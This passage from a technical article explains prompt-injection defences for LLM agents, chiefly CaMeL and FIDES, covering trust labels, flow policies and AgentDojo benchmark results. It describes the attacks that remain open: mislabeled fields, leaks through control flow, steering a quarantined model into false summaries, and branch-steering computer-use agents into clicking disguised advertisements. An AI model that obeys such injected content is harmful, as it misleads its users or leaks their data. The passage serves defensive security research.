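3. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable, and the planner never sees what it contains.
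4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy, using records of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, makes these records explicit as labels. The labels mark each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and list who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ana, Ben and Dana may read one email, and Ben, Dana and Eli may read another, only Ben and Dana may read a summary of both.

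One policy permits a consequential action only if it is based entirely on trusted data. Another permits data to go only to its permitted readers. Developers can also apply a policy to part of a call. In the example, the recipient must come from trusted data, but the summary may be untrusted. The recipient meets this requirement because the user named Dana. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a looser combination in which satisfying either of the first two policies is enough. Data can then go to someone who isn't a permitted reader, but only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it.

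**The exact properties.** In CaMeL, the planner alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. Costa and colleagues also prove a property called explicit secrecy for FIDES. Take two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, that have the same public contents but different secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the operations in one run. Then

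if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂)

The operations therefore never copy a secret into a public place. But the property covers only one fixed sequence of operations, and the choice of sequence can reveal a secret. If the assistant books a public meeting room only when a confidential offer has been accepted, anyone who sees the booking learns about the offer. The proof also does not cover side channels such as timing.

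The guarantees depend on the interpreter, the policy and the labels being correct. If a developer labels a field as trusted when outsiders can write to it, an attacker can use that field to get past the policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to determine in advance how information will flow. Both designs also trust the user's request, so they do not stop a malicious user or protect a user who unknowingly pastes an attacker's text into the request.

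### The cost of separating instructions from data

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. *SecureClaw* (June 2026) compares CaMeL with two other systems that check tool calls, Progent and the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw. The SecureClaw system keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model receives each tool's result before generating its next call.

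| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 60.8% | 53.6% |

On its own, CaMeL's attack success rate of zero would support only the statistical claim that similar attacks succeed at most about 0.5% of the time. CaMeL's design is the reason to expect control-flow integrity to survive new attacks. The completion rates for CaMeL and Progent come from adapted versions of their released code, so the original setups might do better.

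CaMeL is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (September 2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per case with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without a defence, and attributes the difference to repeated model calls for writing code. ToolFence itself, which calls a model only to review tool calls that don't match an expected pattern, took 10.3 seconds.

Costa and colleagues measured how much of the protection comes from the policy. An ordinary GPT-4o agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of legitimate tasks, depending on the type, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so part of the loss comes from models using the system badly.

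Better models will not remove all of the trade-off between security and task completion. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks, the right actions depend on what the data says. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an injection attack tries to make it do. A rule against following any instructions in files would block both the attack and the legitimate task.

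FIDES can relax this rule with constrained decoding. For example, to decide whether to schedule a meeting, the planner can query the quarantined model on whether an email contains a meeting request and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls the email can then change only one bit of the planner's input, which is too little to carry a new instruction but can still cause the planner to schedule an unwanted meeting. The AgentDojo tests did not include constrained decoding.

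### What an attacker can still change

The attacker cannot change the recipient of the email to Dana or add another message, but can still influence the summary in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in an almost identical example. Dana could receive the false account number from the user's own address, which would make it more convincing than in the attacker's email.

The problem is more serious for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. An attacker could not add actions to the program, but could choose which branch ran by misleading the quarantined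 model about what was on the screen. In one test, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. A click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Foerster and colleagues tried extra checks, such as asking another model to confirm what was on the screen, but these did not reliably stop the attacks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) moves more of the enforcement into software that runs without model calls. The extra planning and annotation added 15% to 19% overhead for the two models measured.

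For ordinary text, the quarantined model is a natural place to apply steering, because it reads everything the attacker writes. Steering it to ignore instructions in emails could make a false summary less likely. If the steering failed, Dana might get a false summary, but the payroll file still would not go to the attacker's address.
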